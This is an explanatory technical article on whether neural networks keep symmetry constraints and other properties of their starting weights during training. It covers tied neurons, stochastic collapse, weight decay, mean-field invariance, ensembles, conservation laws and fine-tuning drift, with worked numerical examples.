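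ConstNet was trained for 300 passes through CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. From an ordinary random start, it reached 95.40% accuracy on test images. When its neurons started out identical, it reached 95.46% with dropout, which randomly switched off only about 1% of neurons at each step, and 95.37% with no deliberate noise.

In that last case, rounding on the graphics processor made the identical neurons differ. The processor adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary, and rounding makes the total depend on the order. In double-precision arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Neurons that should have had equal slopes therefore got slightly different ones. When Blumenfeld and colleagues made the processor add in a fixed order, accuracy was only 24.79%. They concluded that the point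 at which all the neurons are identical is "extremely unstable".

Some runs that relied on rounding alone stayed at 10% accuracy, the level of random guessing, for an unpredictable number of passes before they began to learn. The product example behaves similarly because a tiny gap has to grow for a long time before it affects the loss.

A network can also leave an invariant set without benefiting much from the added freedom. In *Is Feature Diversity Necessary in Neural Network Initialization?* (2019), an earlier version of the study, Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry gave groups of neurons identical incoming weights but different random outgoing weights. The neurons' gradients differed from the first step, so they were not constrained to stay identical. Networks with fewer distinct neurons at the start still made more errors on MNIST after 7,500 steps. Mixing 1% of independent random values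 into the incoming weights removed the effect.

Layers that a constraint doesn't cover can make its symmetry harder to break. Blumenfeld and colleagues built a second classifier, LeakyNet, whose 13 layers could each start in one of two ways. A layer could pass each channel on separately, or average all the channels and pass on identical copies of the result. Averaging weakens any differences that have begun to develop in earlier layers. Accuracy fell from 94.05% with no averaging layers to 93.47% with three, 87.85% with five, 44.89% with seven and 29.77% with all 13.

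*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) describes a related test that clones a network's units, continues training and measures how closely the clones still match. Dropout helped the clones diverge, because it switches them off at different times and so gives them different gradients.

Ties between copied neurons can last longer. Yu and colleagues widened a language model by copying neurons, and they attributed the worse results of full copying to neurons that stayed redundant. Rounding error presumably introduced small differences between the copies there too, but either these grew too slowly to matter or something pulled the copies back together.

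### How noise can hold weights together

Noise can keep weights on an invariant set that full-batch training would leave. Take f = w₁w₂x again, with x = 1 and a correct output of −1, but suppose each training label is 5 too high or 5 too low, with equal probability, and SGD uses one example at a time.

Near zero, a step with a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies the gap by 0.6 if the label is too high and by 1.6 if it is too low. The average factor is 1.1, the same as without noise. But one step of each kind multiplies the gap by 0.6 × 1.6 = 0.96, so over a long training run the gap almost certainly shrinks towards zero. The average is misleading because rare runs with many low labels have enormous gaps. The sum w₁ + w₂ also shrinks, so both weights approach zero and the network never solves the task. With a learning rate of 0.01, the factors are 0.96 and 1.06. Their product is 1.018, so the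 gap grows again.

Chen and colleagues call this effect stochastic collapse. They analyse it by approximating SGD with a continuous random process. In one dimension, let θ be the position of the weights relative to an invariant set at θ = 0. The set attracts nearby weights if

L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0

and does not if the sum is negative. L″(0) is the curvature of the average loss. D is the variance of the slope from a single example, multiplied by the learning rate and divided by twice the batch size. It is zero on the invariant set, and D″(0) measures how quickly it increases on either side.

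In the example, the curvature along the line w₂ = −w₁ is −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, D″(0) is 0.1 × 25 = 2.5, so the curvature plus half of D″(0) is 0.25, and the set attracts. With a learning rate of 0.01, the sum is −0.875, and the set doesn't attract. For networks with many weights, Chen and colleagues give a condition that guarantees attraction, but a set that fails it may still attract.

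They looked for collapse in two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. They counted two neurons as identical if their incoming and outgoing weights differed by no more than 10% of the weights' size. Several layers developed large clusters of nearly identical neurons, and higher learning rates typically left fewer independent neurons. The networks started from ordinary random weights, so the neurons in these clusters became nearly identical during training, which is harder than staying that way.

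The evidence on batch size is less clear. The condition depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size, so smaller batches should act much like higher learning rates. But Chen and colleagues found that the number of independent neurons changed in complicated ways.

Fine-tuning often uses a lower learning rate than the original training, which weakens the pull toward an invariant set. In an analysis of a two-layer linear network, an invariant set that attracts the weights at a high learning rate can repel them after the rate drops. The weights take longer to escape if they are already very close to the set, so a long first phase of training can delay the loss of the constraint.

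Stochastic collapse can help to preserve ties between interchangeable neurons, but it can't keep weights exactly on a subspace whose symmetry comes from the data. Swapping two neurons leaves the loss unchanged on every example, so noise can only multiply an existing gap between them. Noise keeps creating new departures when the symmetry is image rotation, because rotating an image leaves only the average loss unchanged. Stochastic collapse is therefore consistent with the MNIST experiment, in which noisier training went with more drift.

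### How weight decay favours symmetric weights

Weight decay acts in both cases. Ziyin studies losses that stay the same when the weights are reflected in a mirror. Swapping two neurons is one such reflection. For example, the weights (0.9, 0.5) and their reflection (0.5, 0.9) both have a squared length of 1.06. Their average, (0.7, 0.7), is unchanged by the reflection, so it lies on the mirror, and its squared length is only 0.98. Weight decay penalises squared length, so it pushes the weights towards the mirror. Ziyin proves that with enough weight decay, every minimum lies on the mirror, as long as there is a limit to how sharply the loss curves downwards.

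Weight decay strong enough to preserve a constraint can also stop the network from learning, and in the product example without label noise it always does. With the penalty (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²) added to the loss, the gap between the weights grows at the rate 1 + w₁w₂ − λ. If λ is greater than 1, the gap dies out, but both weights go to zero, so the network always outputs zero. If λ = 0.5, the tie breaks and the weights settle at about 0.71 and −0.71, which lowers the error part of the loss from 0.5 to 0.125.

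Noise reduces the amount of weight decay required. Ziyin's approximate condition for SGD to collapse onto the mirror is

learning rate > −2 × mean(h) / mean(h²)

where h is the curvature across the mirror for a single example, including the effect of weight decay. This applies when the mean of h is negative, so that full-batch training would leave the mirror. In the example with noisy labels and no weight decay, h is either 4 or −6. Its mean is −1 and its mean square is 26, so the threshold is about 0.077. The exact value is 0.083.

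Ziyin trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without weight decay, then measured how strongly the responses of neurons in the second-to-last layer were correlated. With weight decay, the neurons formed blocks whose members responded in nearly the same way, but such blocks were rare without it.

Ties of this kind can be a problem if training later moves to new tasks. Ziyin argues that a network can lose capacity with each task, because SGD can enter these symmetric states but can't leave them. He suggests adding noise directly to the gradient, or shifting each weight by a small fixed random amount to remove the symmetry. The ConstNet results suggest that rounding error may sometimes be enough to break a tie, but only if the tie is unstable.

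If the loss doesn't have the symmetry, weight decay reduces departures without eliminating them. In the earlier network with targets (1, 0.8), the difference between the two weights settles at 0.2/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 it is 0.1, half its value without weight decay, and no finite amount of weight decay makes it zero.

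## Does a very wide network hold its symmetry better?

A wide network can keep its symmetry better after the constraint is lifted, but mostly because of the smaller training steps that the theory pairs with extra width. The main result, proved in *Symmetries in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Maass Martínez and Fontbona, 2024), is that in the limit of infinite width, training that can change every weight still preserves a symmetry constraint exactly if the data have the same symmetry. The proof describes a network by the distribution of its units rather than by a list of weights.

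### A network as a population of units

Take a network with N hidden units whose output is the average of what the units compute:

f(x) = (1/N) × [σ(x; z₁) + … + σ(x; z_N)]

Here zᵢ lists all the weights of unit i, and σ(x; z) is the output of a unit with weights z for the input x. The order of the units doesn't matter, so it is enough to know what share of them has each setting of the weights. If half the units have z = 0.2 and half have z = 0.6, then f(x) = ½σ(x; 0.2) + ½σ(x; 0.6), whether N is 10 or 10,000. These shares form a distribution μ, and the network becomes an average over it:

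f_μ(x) = ∫ σ(x; z) dμ(z)

As N grows, μ can approach a smooth curve, like a histogram with ever finer bars. The mean-field limit describes a very wide network by this distribution.

Training moves the units and so changes μ. Without weight decay or added noise, the change follows

∂μ_t/∂t = div( μ_t(z) G(μ_t, z) )

The left side is the rate at which the share of units near z changes at time t. G(μ_t, z) is the slope of the loss for a unit at z. To compute it, multiply how the unit's output changes with its weights by how the loss changes with the network's output for each example, then average over the data. Units move against this slope. The divergence, div, totals the flow of units into and out of the area near z, so the share there rises when more units arrive than leave.

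For example, suppose each unit computes zx, the correct output is x, and the inputs have mean zero and variance one. The network then outputs mx, where m is the average of z over all units. If the loss is half the squared error, G = m − 1 for every unit. When half the units have z = 0 and half have z = 1, m is 0.5 and every unit moves upwards at speed 0.5. Units affect one another only through the network's output.

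Maass Martínez and Fontbona also allow weight decay and deliberate noise:

∂μ_t/∂t = div( μ_t (G + τ∇r) ) + βΔμ_t

The function r(z) is a penalty on a unit's weights, such as their squared length. Its slope is ∇r, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The last term spreads the distribution in all directions, and β sets the strength of the noise that causes this.

Earlier work had shown that SGD follows this flow over any fixed training time as N goes to infinity. One condition is that each unit's step shrinks in proportion to 1/N. A network with ten times as many units therefore takes ten times as many steps, each a tenth as large, to cover the same training time.

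### Symmetry of the whole and symmetry of each unit

Suppose each unit computes tanh(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), and the symmetry swaps the two inputs. If half the units have weights (0.9, 0.5) and half have (0.5, 0.9), swapping the inputs exchanges the two halves and does not change the network's output. Maass Martínez and Fontbona call such a distribution weakly invariant, meaning that transforming every unit gives back the same distribution, even though individual units may change.

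A distribution is strongly invariant if every unit satisfies the constraint by itself, which here means w₁ = w₂, as an equivariant architecture would require. Every strongly invariant distribution is also weakly invariant, but weak invariance is much easier to get. Random starting weights from an ordinary Gaussian are weakly invariant in the infinite-width limit, because (0.9, 0.5) is as likely as (0.5, 0.9).

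A weakly invariant network has the functional property but not the structural one, and forcing the structure on it usually changes what it computes. Projecting the two kinds of unit onto the constraint subspace turns both into (0.7, 0.7). For the input (2, 0), the original network outputs ½tanh(1.8) + ½tanh(1.0) = 0.854, while the projected network outputs tanh(1.4) = 0.885. If the units were linear, the two networks would agree on every input.

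### Why free training keeps both

If the data, the loss and the activation functions meet the earlier conditions, a distribution and its transformed version have the same expected loss.

Write Qz for the transformed weights of one unit and Qμ for the distribution after every unit has been transformed. Differentiating the expected loss then gives

G(Qμ, Qz) = Q G(μ, z)

This is the earlier rule for gradients, now applied to one unit in a population.

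Training preserves weak invariance. If the starting distribution is weakly invariant, applying the symmetry transformation to every unit at every moment of training gives a second history with the same starting distribution. This history also satisfies the same flow equation, because the slopes transform along with the units. The equation has only one solution from a given start, so the two histories are identical and the distribution stays symmetric.

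If the start is strongly invariant, then Qz = z for every unit and Qμ = μ. The earlier argument for a single list of weights therefore applies to each unit, so no unit leaves the constraint subspace.

Maass Martínez and Fontbona also compare training methods. With symmetric data and a weakly invariant start, free training follows the same path as full data augmentation and feature averaging, which averages the network's outputs over all transformations of the input. From a strongly invariant start, training under the enforced constraint also follows that path, so releasing the constraint does not change the path in the limit.

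In the strongly invariant case, the theorem allows deliberate noise only if it acts within the subspace, because ordinary Gaussian noise pushes units in every direction and immediately moves them off it. This assumption excludes one obvious way for a constraint to break.

### What width removes

Strong invariance survives exact gradient descent at any N. Maass Martínez and Fontbona describe it as surviving only at large N, which is right for SGD. The argument about slopes depends only on the symmetry of the expected loss, not on the number of units. The flow equation also allows a starting distribution of five points, each holding a fifth of the units. Without injected noise, the equation is then gradient flow for a five-unit network, so the theorem already covers that network. This agrees with the finite-width theorem of Nordenfors and colleagues.

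Small networks leave the subspace under SGD because random batches aren't symmetric, even when the data as a whole are. Smaller steps reduce the effect. Suppose each of 100 steps opens a gap of 0.1 between two tied weights, in a random direction. The gaps partly cancel, and the typical total is 0.1 × √100 = 1. If 10,000 steps a hundredth as large cover the same training time, each opens a gap of 0.001, and the typical total is 0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1. The useful part of the gradient points the same way each time, so it adds up to the same amount in both cases.

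De Bortoli, Durmus and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Propagation of Chaos for SGD in Wide Neural Networks*, worked out how fast this noise disappears. They compared a unit's path in a network of N units with its path in the limit. If each unit's step is proportional to 1/N, the mean squared distance between the paths is at most

C × ( 1/(N × M) + 1/N )

where M is the batch size and C depends on the training time. The first term comes from sampling noise. The second remains even with enormous batches, because N random starting units never match the limiting distribution exactly. It doesn't threaten a released constraint, since units that all start inside the subspace represent another strongly invariant distribution.

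If the steps shrink more slowly, in proportion to 1/√N, the noise term also falls only as 1/√N, so a thousandfold increase in width reduces it by a factor of about 32 instead of 1,000. If each unit's step stays fixed, the noise remains even at infinite width, and lopsided batches can keep pushing units off the subspace. These bounds apply to a continuous approximation of SGD in which each unit receives independent noise, whereas in real SGD all the units see the same batch.

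The constant C can also grow with training time, which matters if the subspace is unstable. Suppose noise creates a departure of size 1/√N, which then grows exponentially at a rate of 1, as in the earlier product example. The departure reaches size 1 after about 4.3 time units with 5,000 units, and after about 6.6 with 500,000. Making the network a hundred times wider delays this by only about 2.3 time units. A wide network may therefore leave an unstable subspace late, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it stays there indefinitely.

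### A teacher, a student and a swap

Maass Martínez and Fontbona tested their predictions on a small problem with two inputs and two outputs. Each unit multiplied the input by a 2×2 matrix and applied a smooth, bounded function to both results. Swapping the inputs had to swap the outputs, and a single unit satisfies this when its matrix has the form

```
a  b
b  a
```

This leaves two free numbers instead of four.

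A student network learned to copy the outputs of a fixed teacher network with five units. The "arbitrary" teacher had no symmetry. One of its units had −0.5 and 0.25 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A weakly invariant teacher combined the same five units with their swapped copies. A strongly invariant teacher had five units inside the subspace. The inputs were Gaussian and symmetric in every case.

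Maass Martínez and Fontbona trained student networks with between 5 and 5,000 units, running each set-up 10 times. The students started inside the constraint subspace, but all their weights were free to change during training. The small amount of injected noise acted only within the subspace. At the end, they measured how far the units were from the subspace, relative to the size of their weights.

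With either symmetric teacher, wider students stayed closer to the subspace, as predicted. The result for the weakly invariant teacher surprised Maass Martínez and Fontbona, because that teacher's units lie outside the subspace, so a student might have copied it better by leaving. But on symmetric data, training does not move a student that is exactly inside the subspace toward better solutions outside it.

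With the arbitrary teacher, the student readily left the subspace and copied the teacher more accurately than the constrained network could. The theorem covers only symmetric data, so it doesn't predict this result, but the two-weight network with targets (1, 0.8) behaved the same way.

Two details of the experiment suggest that width itself didn't cause the effect. Each unit's step was 50/N times its slope, and training lasted 20N steps with 20 fresh examples in each. The smallest students, with five units, therefore took 100 steps with a multiplier of 10 and saw 2,000 examples, while the largest took 100,000 steps with a multiplier of 0.01 and saw 2 million. Training five units with the small steps would have separated the effect of width from that of step size, but nobody ran that test.

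Augmentation provides a partial check. Students trained with augmentation or feature averaging stayed in the subspace at almost every width, even with the arbitrary teacher. Five units were enough to keep them there when the symmetry was built into the training signal. If a batch contains each example and its swapped copy, its gradient is exactly symmetric, so there is no asymmetric noise for width to suppress.

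Students with ordinary Gaussian starting weights also had more symmetric populations of units when they were wider, but never as symmetric as those of students that started in the subspace. A random sample of five units is rarely balanced, so the Gaussian students needed many units just to start close to weak invariance.

The arbitrary-teacher result led Maass Martínez and Fontbona to suggest a way to find which constraint suits a data set. The method starts all the weights at zero and trains the network. If the units leave the permitted subspace, it adds their average direction of departure to that subspace and restarts training inside it, repeating until the units stay. In their example, the units left the zero point and then a line, but stayed in the correct two-dimensional subspace. This is one simple, artificial case, and the method is not yet guaranteed to work, but it shows how a constraint's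 survival under free training can serve as evidence about the data.

### Where the guarantee stops

The theory requires each unit's output to be bounded and differentiable, which excludes ReLU. Maass Martínez and Fontbona call this condition very restrictive, though it is standard in mean-field work. The theory also assumes networks that are shallow in the sense that the number of units grows while each unit stays the same size, though a unit may be a small network with several layers. It therefore doesn't cover a language model whose many successive layers all become wider.

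A more practical difficulty for fine-tuning is that the data must be symmetric. A fixed set of photographs without their mirror images is slightly asymmetric, even if the distribution they were drawn from is symmetric. Repeated training on the same photographs pushes the network away from symmetry in the same direction each time, so the error accumulates. Widening the network doesn't reduce this error, although more data or augmentation does.

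The survival of a constraint can also be a disadvantage. When the data are symmetric, averaging a distribution over the group never raises the expected loss, because the loss is convex in the network's output. So if a best distribution exists, some weakly invariant distribution is equally good. But Maass Martínez and Fontbona give an example in which no strongly invariant distribution is as good.

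The task is to compute the squared distance of a point from the centre of a disc of radius 1. Quarter turns don't change this distance. Each unit computes Wσ(A·x + B), where A holds two incoming weights, and the quarter turns rotate A but leave W and B unchanged. A half turn changes A to −A, so a unit can satisfy the constraint only if A = 0. Then no unit's output depends on the input, so the network outputs a constant. If the points are spread evenly over the disc, the best constant is 0.5 and the mean squared error is 1/12, or about 0.083. An unconstrained network can make the error as small as desired with enough units.

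Releasing the constrained network doesn't help by itself. At A = 0, the slope for A is proportional to the average of the error times x. Opposite points on the disc have the same error, so their contributions cancel and A stays at zero. With exact training, the network therefore never learns the task, at any width. As with the tied weights in the earlier product example, only noise could let the network escape this point.

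### Many networks that are symmetric on average

The idea of weak invariance also applies to an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several networks trained separately from different random starts. Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, proved that the average over infinitely many infinitely wide networks is exactly equivariant if every network trains on fully augmented data. This holds throughout training and for every input, even one unlike the training data, although the individual networks generally aren't equivariant. Their proof uses a different wide-network limit, in which each weight barely changes during training.

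The test used a simple model of magnetism, a 5×5 grid of spins whose energy stays the same when the grid is rotated a quarter turn. On inputs far from the training data, a single network's predictions for the four orientations varied by about 82% of a typical energy. The averaged predictions of large ensembles of wide networks varied by about 0.8% of a typical energy.

A more practical test used an ensemble of 100 convolutional networks trained on pictures of clothing in 16 orientations. On handwritten digits, which were not in the training data, the ensemble gave the same answer for an average of 15.24 of the 16 orientations. With augmentation but no ensemble, the average was 12.77. A network with the rotation symmetry built in scored 15.08 rather than 16 because turning a pixel image by less than 90 degrees requires interpolation.

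*Equivariant Neural Tangent Kernels* (2024) shows that, at infinite width and with squared-error loss, the average of ordinary networks trained on augmented data can equal the average of networks with group convolutions. Group convolutions build in symmetry by sharing weights across rotations as well as positions. The two architectures must correspond in a specific way, and the averages then match throughout training, apart from small corrections due to the finite learning rate.

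An ensemble's average can be symmetric even if its networks aren't wide. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) proves this for networks of any width, trained with either gradient flow or SGD with random augmentation. The argument resembles the one for weak invariance, with whole networks in place of units. If a set of starting weights is as likely as its transformed version, and each batch is as likely as its rotated version, then a trained network is also as likely as its transformed version, so their differences cancel in the average.

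The architecture must also permit the transformed weights. The study tested this condition with ensembles of 1,000 small networks trained on digits rotated by random quarter turns, using the cross-shaped and skewed filters described earlier. Starting the skewed filters symmetrically required setting their corner weights to zero. The table shows the average number of orientations, out of four, that received the same answer as the upright image.

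| Filters and starting weights | Digits | Photographs, not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-shaped, symmetric start | 3.97 | 3.89 |
| Skewed, symmetric start | 3.96 | 3.82 |
| Skewed, ordinary random start | 3.91 | 3.66 |

The ensembles rank in the order the theorem suggests, but the gaps between them are small. Even the cross-shaped ensemble falls short of 4, probably because 1,000 networks only approximate the true average. The skewed ensembles come closer to symmetry than the theory can explain. The skewed ensemble with the ordinary start also became more symmetric during training, which hints that augmentation may make a skewed ensemble more symmetric.

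The theorem can apply to released constraints, since networks that start inside the constraint subspace satisfy its condition on starting weights because transforming those weights changes nothing. If training continues with random augmentation and the architecture permits the transformed weights, each network can drift off the subspace, but it is equally likely to drift in the mirrored direction. The average over many such runs therefore keeps the symmetry exactly, even though any one network may have lost it.

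## How much of its starting weights does a trained network remember?

Designers also choose properties of the starting weights that no symmetry of the data preserves, such as their overall scale and their relative size in successive layers. Sometimes they make the weight matrices orthogonal, so that multiplying a vector by one preserves its length. Nothing enforces these choices once training begins. How long they last depends much more on the optimiser, the learning rate and weight decay than on the number of passes through the data.

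### A balance that gradient flow preserves

Take f = w₁w₂x again, with inputs of mean zero and variance one, and let the correct output be yx. Write e = w₁w₂ − y for the error in the network's coefficient. The slope for w₁ is then e·w₂, and the slope for w₂ is e·w₁. Under gradient flow, the squares of the weights change at these rates:

d(w₁²)/dt = 2w₁ × (−e·w₂) = −2e·w₁w₂
d(w₂²)/dt = 2w₂ × (−e·w₁) = −2e·w₁w₂

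w₁² and w₂² change at the same rate, so the imbalance D = w₁² − w₂² stays constant whatever the correct output is. Such a rule is usually called a conservation law.

The same argument works for a whole neuron that contributes uσ(v·x), where v lists its incoming weights and u its outgoing ones. The rates of change of the squared lengths of u and v differ only in that the first contains σ(v·x) where the second contains σ′(v·x) × (v·x). For linear units and ReLU, σ(z) equals σ′(z) × z, so the two squared lengths change at the same rate and their difference stays constant. Arjevani and Field traced this difference to the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks.

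Suppose the correct output is 2x. Weights that start at 2 and 0.5 have D = 3.75, and gradient flow takes them to about 2.15 and 0.93. Weights that start at 1 and 1 have D = 0 and end at 1.41 and 1.41. Both networks compute x at the start and 2x at the end, so testing their outputs can't distinguish them. But their weights still differ. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) shows that the final value of w₁² + w₂² is √(D² + 4p²), where p is the final product. That is 5.48 for the first network and 4 for the second. During fine-tuning, the product changes at the rate −e(w₁² + w₂²), so the first network starts learning the same new task 37% faster.

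### How finite steps and weight decay erode it

With a learning rate of η, one step of ordinary gradient descent multiplies D by exactly 1 − η²e². At (2, 0.5) the error is −1, so a step with η = 0.1 lowers D by 1%, as in the earlier example of a single ReLU neuron. A step with η = 0.01 leads to (2.005, 0.52) and lowers D by only 0.01%. Ten of these small steps cover the same training time as the large one but lower D by less than 0.1% in total. The decrease in D also depends on the squared error, so it nearly stops once the network fits its data.

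Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, prove a similar result for SGD. If the gradients stay bounded, the expected drift in a conserved quantity is at most proportional to the sum of the squared learning rates. In their ResNet-18 experiments, the drift grew with the square of the learning rate, though each run lasted only 50 steps.

Weight decay acts more directly by shrinking both weights in proportion to their size. Under gradient flow, the imbalance D therefore falls as e^(−2λt), where λ is the strength of the decay. With λ = 0.0005 and a learning rate of 0.1, about 37% of the imbalance remains after 10,000 steps and less than 1% after 50,000.

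Adam breaks the conservation law in a different way. A simplified version moves both weights by the same amount at each step. One step of 0.1 from (2, 0.5) leads to (2.1, 0.6), and D *rises* to 4.05. The change is 8% instead of 1%, and is roughly proportional to the learning rate, not to its square. Under simplified Adam, this tiny network instead conserves the difference between the weights' absolute values, which stays at 1.5. Marcotte and colleagues searched numerically for such quantities in wider two-layer linear networks and found none.

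### Which modern layers have conservation laws

Marcotte and colleagues also extend the theory to residual networks and transformers. A residual block adds its input to its output. This doesn't change how the output varies with the block's weights, so the block has the same laws with or without the added input. A convolutional ReLU block has one law for each hidden channel, which balances the filters leading out of the channel against those leading in. In attention, which a language model uses to combine information from different words, the laws balance the "query" weights against the "key" weights and the "value" weights against the "output" weights.

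The main building blocks provably have no other conservation laws that hold for every data set, so very little about the starting weights is guaranteed to survive training. A ReLU block with 512 inputs, 2,048 hidden neurons and 512 outputs has about 2.1 million weights but only 2,048 conserved numbers.

Current language models have even fewer conservation laws. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) show in *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* that feedforward blocks with GELU or SiLU, two smooth relatives of ReLU, have none. Doubling a positive input to ReLU doubles the output, but GELU turns 1 into 0.84 and 2 into 1.95, so it lacks ReLU's rescaling symmetry. SwiGLU, now the most common choice in large models, multiplies two streams of numbers, only one of which passes through SiLU. It still has a conservation law, but only for the weights that produce the other stream and the outgoing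 weights.

Tran and colleagues also confirm that the attention laws are complete for attention with several heads. Rotary position encoding, a popular way to give the model each word's position, removes most of the laws linking queries and keys, reducing their number from 8,256 to 64 for a head of width 128. Neither analysis covers normalisation layers. Developers usually train language models with AdamW, which combines Adam's steps with weight decay, so even the remaining laws don't hold in practice.

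### What a good start guarantees

The theory of signal propagation explains why the starting scale matters. Suppose a linear layer has n inputs and independent random weights with variance σ²/n. On average, it multiplies the squared size of its input by σ². After 50 such layers, the squared size has grown about 14,000-fold if σ = 1.1 and shrunk about 38,000-fold if σ = 0.9. With σ = 1, it stays the same on average. ReLU discards half the squared size on average, so ReLU networks need σ² = 2. Gradients pass back through the same matrices, so a poor scale also makes them explode or vanish. In linear networks, orthogonal matrices prevent this by preserving the size of every input exactly.

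These guarantees cover only the first step. After that, the weights are no longer independent random numbers, and the matrices are generally no longer orthogonal. But a relation between the layers can remain. In a two-layer linear network with first-layer matrix V and second-layer matrix U, gradient flow preserves UᵀU − VVᵀ. If both matrices start out square and orthogonal, this difference starts at zero and stays there, so the layers remain balanced, but they can stop being orthogonal. In the smallest case, the network above whose two weights started at 1, both weights ended at 1.41, so each layer now stretches its input by 41%.

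### Twenty-five starting scales

Das and colleagues measured how much the scale of a network's starting weights still matters after training. They trained ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 from 25 starting scales between 0.1 and 2.5, where 1 is a conventional choice. They used five optimisers, five batch sizes and ten random seeds, for a total of 6,250 networks. Each trained for 300 passes through the data, with a learning rate that started at 0.001 and gradually fell. Their measure of "initialization memory" is the gap between the best and worst average test accuracy across the 25 scales.

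With SGD and batches of 128 images, accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, a spread of 26.5 percentage points before rounding, even though accuracy on the training images was at least 99.5% at every scale. The spread was only 4.3 points with Adam, 4.7 with AdamW and 4.0 with Muon. Adam was run without weight decay here, so weight decay can't explain the difference.

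Longer training with SGD didn't remove the spread, which was still about 26 points after 5,000 passes, although this test used one seed and five scales. This fits the two-weight example, in which erosion stops once the error is gone. But a standard tuned recipe, with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and randomly altered images, reached 94.2% from both the smallest and the largest scale, though Das and colleagues didn't test it on the scales in between.

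The problem was different in deeper networks, where the starting scale determined whether the network trained properly at all. With SGD and a starting scale of 2.5, the 56-layer version reached only about 61% accuracy on its training images. Signal-propagation theory addresses this problem.

Part of the SGD result probably comes from batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard mean and spread. Doubling the weights before batch normalisation leaves the network's function unchanged but halves their gradient. Each update is then half as large on weights that are twice as large, so its relative effect falls to a quarter. Going from a scale of 0.1 to 2.5 cuts the relative effect by a factor of 625, so a large start acts much like a very low learning rate. The gradient is also perpendicular to the weights, so gradient flow keeps the weights' length constant and the relative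 effect stays small. Consistent with this, the final length of the weights followed the starting length under SGD, while the adaptive methods brought different starts to similar lengths.

### Three forgetting clocks

The number of passes is a poor guide to how much of the starting scale remains. Das and colleagues propose three better clocks:

SGD clock = sum of squared learning rates ÷ batch size
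weight-decay clock = λ × sum of learning rates
adaptive clock = sum of learning rates

Under plain SGD, a conserved quantity set by the starting weights changes slowly, because gradient steps disturb it only in proportion to η², where η is the learning rate. The part of this disturbance that comes from sampling noise shrinks with larger batches. Weight decay of strength λ shrinks the quantity by a factor of e^(−2λt) over time t, and Adam disturbs it in proportion to η.

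If we ignore the learning rate decay, the SGD clock reads about 0.0007 after the main SGD run at batch size 128, and only 0.012 after 5,000 passes. With a batch size of 16 and a learning rate of 0.01, it reaches 4.7 in 300 passes, and the spread falls to 9.7 points. Adam's own clock reads about 94 after the main run at batch size 128.

Runs that combined SGD with weight decay allow a stricter check, because different settings can give the same reading:

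| Batch size | Learning rate | Weight decay | Weight-decay clock | Spread in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.75 | 16.0 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.94 | 17.4 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 18.5 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 7.5 | 0.4 |

The two runs with a reading of 0.94 have nearly the same spread, even though their learning rates differ tenfold. The agreement is only approximate, and most of these figures come from a single seed. Das and colleagues prove the underlying results for linear networks and propose the clocks as an organising principle for real networks. They haven't tested language models.

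### Lazy and feature-learning training

The starting scale also affects how a network learns. Suppose w₁w₂ has to rise by 1. If both weights start at 10, they only need to reach about 10.05. The product's slope with respect to each weight is the other weight, so the slopes hardly change and the network behaves almost like a linear model with fixed features. This is called lazy training. If both weights start at 0.1, they have to grow about tenfold and the features change substantially, which is called feature-learning or "rich" training.

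Wide networks can train lazily because many tiny changes add up. Suppose an output is the sum of 10,000 inputs, each 1 or −1, multiplied by weights chosen at random to be 1 or −1. Its typical size is √10,000 = 100. Changing every weight by 0.01, or 1%, in the direction that raises the output for one particular set of inputs raises that output by 100, as much as its typical size. Gerken and Kessel's theorem about ensembles uses a lazy limit of this kind, whereas units can move a long way in the mean-field limit.

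Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, whose sizes partly depend on choices made before pretraining. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) analyze this dependence in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, using diagonal linear networks, which multiply each input by its own hidden weight and readout weight. They pretrain such a network, reset its readout weights and fine-tune it. Many solutions fit the new data, and fine-tuning reaches the one with the lowest total penalty. They derive an exact formula for this penalty.

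With a small starting scale of 0.001, layers of equal size and readout weights reset to almost zero, the penalty for giving an input a coefficient of 1 in fine-tuning depends on pretraining. The penalty is 0.078 if pretraining gave the input a coefficient of 3.16, and 2.95 if pretraining didn't use the input. Fine-tuning is therefore strongly biased toward reusing old features. If 99.5% of the squared starting size was in the readout layer instead, the penalties become 1.59 and 5.26, and the ratio between them falls from 38 to 3.3.

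The initial balance between the layers has no effect on the function that pretraining finds. But gradient flow preserves this balance throughout pretraining, and the balance then affects what the network learns in fine-tuning.

Anguita and colleagues also prove that a network can't have the strongest possible bias toward both reusing old features and using few features, although intermediate settings give some of each. They then pretrained ResNet-18 on 98 image classes and fine-tuned it on two others, repeating this for 50 random splits. Giving the earlier layers smaller starting weights improved accuracy after fine-tuning, as the theory suggests, although the ranking of individual settings wasn't always consistent.

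### How far fine-tuning moves a language model

Fine-tuning can change a language model's behaviour while barely moving its weights. The smallest reported changes come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning moved the attention and feedforward weights of a 14-billion-weight model by about 0.11% of their length. In a 32-billion-weight model trained with LoRA, the figure was about 0.016%. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports about 0.14% for two other models, using a similar measure.

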